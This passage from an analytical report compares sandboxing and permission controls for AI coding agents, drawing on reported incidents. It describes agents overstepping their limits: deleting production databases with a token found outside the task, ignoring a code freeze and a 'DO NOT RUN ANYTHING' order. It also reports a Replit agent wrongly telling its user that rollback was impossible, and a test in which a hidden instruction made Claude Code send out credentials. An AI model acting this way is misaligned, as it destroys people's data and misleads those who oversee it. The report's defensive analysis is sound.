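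A person is also no protection if an attacker deceives them. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a harmful instruction hidden in an ordinary-looking request. The agent sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's own safeguards treated it as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that only a sandbox's limits on files and network traffic, which apply no matter who requests an action, would have helped.

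If the agent chooses the wrong volume, the sandbox can't detect the mistake, but an engineer might if the prompt shows more than an identifier. It could include the volume's name, its size, and the dates of its last use and latest backup. If the agent makes 50 calls and only two of them change production, the sandbox can handle the other 48 without a prompt, so the engineer only has to review two.

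The read-only agents in the survey go further by having a person review one plan and then carry it out. This uses people's attention well, but the repair can't begin until someone is available. If the database server's disk fills up at three in the morning and the engineer on call needs 20 minutes to get to a computer, the company waits longer than it would for any sandbox. A wrapper function that can delete only expired temporary files could free enough space to keep the database running until the engineer reaches a computer.

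## Case reports: agents that damaged live systems

Read-only access or a narrow wrapper protects a live system only if the agent has no other route to it. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, an agent had more access than its users realised, or found a key that gave it more.

Most public accounts of these incidents come from people with something at stake, such as a customer who lost data or a company that sells the agent. Publicity also seems to depend on who made the mistake. On 13 April 2026, a customer of Railway, which hosts other companies' software, found that two storage volumes were in conflict and that the database wouldn't start. The customer then deleted the wrong volume through Railway's API. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread about the deletion in Railway's help forum, mentions no AI agent and drew a single reply.

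Eleven days later, an agent deleted another customer's production volume with the same API operation. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the founder's post about it had more than 6.8 million views within a week. Public reports therefore probably exaggerate the share of such accidents that agents cause. They also leave out the tasks in which an agent with equally broad access did no harm.

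### The PocketOS deletion

The second customer was PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, a Friday. The founder described it on X the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the events ran as follows:

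1. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment.
2. It encountered a credential mismatch and, without asking, set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume.
3. It searched for an API token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent Railway a single web request with the token and a volume's identifier.
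5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. The volume's backups disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds, so a person watching the agent would have had little chance to stop it.

By Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment service Stripe was still billing some new customers who were missing from the restored database, a kind of inconsistency that research on rollback predicts.

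Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes at once. Railway's staff knew about the difference, because the employee who replied to antjanlaban explained that API deletions were immediate and permanent.

### Conflicting reports of the task, the token and the recovery

The founder and the provider agree that nobody asked the agent to delete anything. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, describes the deletion as the agent's attempt to fix something unrelated. Neither account explains how the agent came to use a production volume's identifier while working on staging.

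Reports differ more about the token. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls it an AWS key. This must be wrong, because Crane and Abdelwahab print the same command, which sends the token to Railway.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane had created its token to add and remove web domains, and writes that every Railway token in effect permits everything. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to a single workspace, project or environment within a project, and that this token had the broadest scope available. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

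Crane's claim was too sweeping, since Abdelwahab's list is specific and customers can easily check it. But these options limit only where a token works, not what it can do there. If PocketOS needed to manage domains for its production services, a token restricted to production could presumably still have deleted the production volume. Railway offers finer permissions for outside applications that act on a user's behalf, but Crane had a good reason to want them for ordinary tokens too.

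Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a post in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all of it back. Techzine reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the past few months of data, which matches Crane's first post, written about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

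Leib dates Crane's announcement to Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Crane and Railway's chief executive both say the restoration took 30 minutes, but they count from when they got in touch. Crane is inconsistent about that contact in the first post, quoting a reply from the chief executive and later complaining that he hadn't responded publicly.

Crane blamed Railway for keeping backups in the same volume as the data, and Railway's *Backups* lists as a limitation that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the website, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. It is unclear from these statements which copy Railway used. Either way, PocketOS couldn't restore its recent data itself and had to wait for Railway.

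The customer from 13 April had also asked for any backup from Railway's infrastructure, but the employee who replied offered none. It's unclear whether Railway could have recovered that volume as well.

### The agent's explanation and Railway's remedy

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, though several headlines called it a confession. The model wrote it afterward, in response to an accusing question, and nothing shows that it describes the process that produced the deletion request. The rule the agent quoted also fits the incident poorly, since it forbids destructive Git commands, and the agent had sent a web request to a hosting company.

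The printed command is much better evidence, because the customer and the provider both published it despite disagreeing on other points. The agent's reply does suggest that its prompt contained safety instructions, and Crane confirms that they matched the project's rules. He concludes that the API and the token system have to enforce such rules, which is fair whatever led the model to break them.

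A week later, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. When sungkhum raised the problem in the help forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, Railway confirmed that API deletions had lacked the grace period that website deletions already had.

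Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person. He also suggested typing the volume's name, but an agent can do that too. A text message would work, but it would interrupt the unattended scripts that companies use to deploy software through the API. Recoverable deletion protects the data and leaves those scripts working.

Abdelwahab claims that the problem can't happen again. This is true at most for deleted volumes that somebody notices are gone within 48 hours. An agent with the database password could still empty every table without deleting the volume. He also recommends Railway's MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on the user's disk. He writes that an agent can't "go rogue" there, but an agent that has a shell and finds an old token can ignore the MCP server and contact the API directly, as the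 agent at PocketOS did.

### Replit: one database for development and production

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts the finished applications. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was not supposed to change anything.

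The freeze was only an instruction. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's own company, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The application also used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so every test the agent ran could damage real records. In 2026, misconfigured test environments also let agents reach real organisations' systems.

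After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback wouldn't work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback, so it may just have been wrong. A user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data, which is another reason to check an agent's account of an accident against the provider's records.

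The Stack (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, who called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company had begun to separate development from production databases automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, a program finds its database through a setting that contains the database's address. The setting contains the development address in the agent's sessions and the production address in the published application. The agent can then run the same destructive command without affecting live data, provided it can't find the production address somewhere else.

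### The AWS outage and Kiro

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services customers use to track their spending, failed in one of the company's 39 regions, according to an Amazon statement quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. The cause is disputed. The Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper cited unnamed sources in claiming that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes.

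In a public rebuttal that GeekWire calls unusual, Amazon attributes the outage to a misconfigured role, a set of permissions that AWS assigns to a person or program. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and says that no customer enquired about the interruption. It also denies the newspaper's claim of a second incident at AWS.

These accounts can both be true, despite Amazon's tone. A role with too many permissions explains why AWS carried out the deletion, while the newspaper's sources describe why Kiro requested it. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the permissions, and outsiders can't question the newspaper's sources. Either way, narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion. Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

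Press reports also linked AI tools to later outages of Amazon's online store. Amazon replied in a second statement that only one of those incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. These accounts give too little detail to judge which control would have helped.

### A television edit and files on a user's own computer

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, destroying months of work. The word "reportedly" in the headline is a reason to treat the account with caution. "Production" is ambiguous, since a television company may use the word for any server that holds material for a programme. If the agent ran on another machine, the deletion still affected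 a system outside its own. The loss suggests that no usable second copy existed.

By contrast, two older complaints about Cursor seem to concern files and programs on users' own computers. Crane mentions a user who asked the agent to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation, applications, personal data and the operating system. In a case from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged this but ran more commands. It deleted files and shut down programs that were running. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that should have prevented this. Crane collected these cases to criticise Cursor and tells them second-hand, so the details are uncertain.

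### Which control would have prevented each loss

The table shows whether each of five controls would have helped in each case. "Yes" means the control, if in place, would have prevented the loss or made it reversible, assuming the reports are accurate.

| Case | Process sandbox | Blocked network | Scoped credential | Recoverable deletion | Separate backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes, if it hid the token | Yes, unless the task needed Railway's API | Yes, if limited to staging or to domain changes | Yes | Yes, but recovery took about two days |
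| Railway customer on 13 April (no agent mentioned) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replit | No | No | Yes, for a separate development database | Yes, rollback worked | Yes |
| AWS Cost Explorer | No | No | Yes | Possibly | Unlikely, because the reports describe an outage and no lost data |
| Television edit | Only if the task didn't need the server | Only if the task didn't need the server | Yes, without permission to delete | Yes | Yes |
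| Files on a user's computer | Yes, outside the project folder | No | No | Yes, with file snapshots | Yes |

PocketOS is the only case of damage to a remote system that a sandbox alone could clearly have prevented. The agent apparently had no key of its own that could delete the volume, since it had to search for one. If a sandbox had hidden the file with the token, Railway would have rejected the deletion request. The agent would still have had its credential mismatch and would probably have had to ask a person, which is what Crane wanted.

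Whether a sandbox would have protected the token depends on which files it let the agent read. Many sandboxes mainly restrict where an agent can write, which would have left the token readable. Even a rule that allowed reading only in the project folder would have failed if the token was in that folder. In that case, the operator would have had to block the file by name or, better, keep the token out of the project. Abdelwahab says only that the token was on the user's machine.

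A sandbox without network access would also have stopped the request. But if the staging task legitimately used Railway, the operator would have had to allow the API's address, which is the same for staging and production. Filtering requests by path wouldn't have helped either, because Railway's API receives different operations at one path, and the printed command puts both "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier in the request body. The filter would have had to read the body, and someone would have had to give it a list of production volumes.

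In the Replit and AWS cases, by contrast, the agents were using access they had been given for their work. Replit's agent needed a database to build and test the application, and if the newspaper's sources are right, engineers had let Kiro change the environment. Hiding those credentials would have prevented the damage, but the agents could not have done their work. The remedy was to give them narrower access, such as the address of a development database or a role without permission to delete the environment.

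The 13 April accident most strongly supports the feasibility objection. The customer needed to delete a production volume but chose the wrong one of two. Any credential that permitted the right deletion would probably also have permitted the wrong one, unless somebody had already marked which volume to keep. Only a way to undo the deletion, or a copy stored elsewhere, would have brought the data back.

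Recoverable deletion would have helped PocketOS more than the backups did. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so with the 48-hour grace period he might have restored the volume himself before most of his customers noticed. The disaster backups saved the data, but only after the rental companies had spent a weekend without their recent bookings. A backup that PocketOS could have restored itself would have shortened the wait, though bookings made after the last copy would still have been missing.

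An ordinary sandbox is the right tool for protecting files on the user's own computer. If it limits writing to the project folder, an agent searching for duplicate articles can't destroy the operating system. The agent can still destroy a dissertation inside that folder, so the user also needs a snapshot or another copy. A scoped credential doesn't help here because no outside service checks the deletion.

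The PocketOS outage also helps put the time objection in perspective. If a restricted process added 10 milliseconds per call, an agent would have to make more than 17 million calls to accumulate two days of delay. An hour of a car rental company's downtime probably also costs more than an hour of an agent's waiting, which further favours the sandbox. But the comparison also depends on how often agents make such mistakes and how many the sandbox would stop, and incident reports can't show either.
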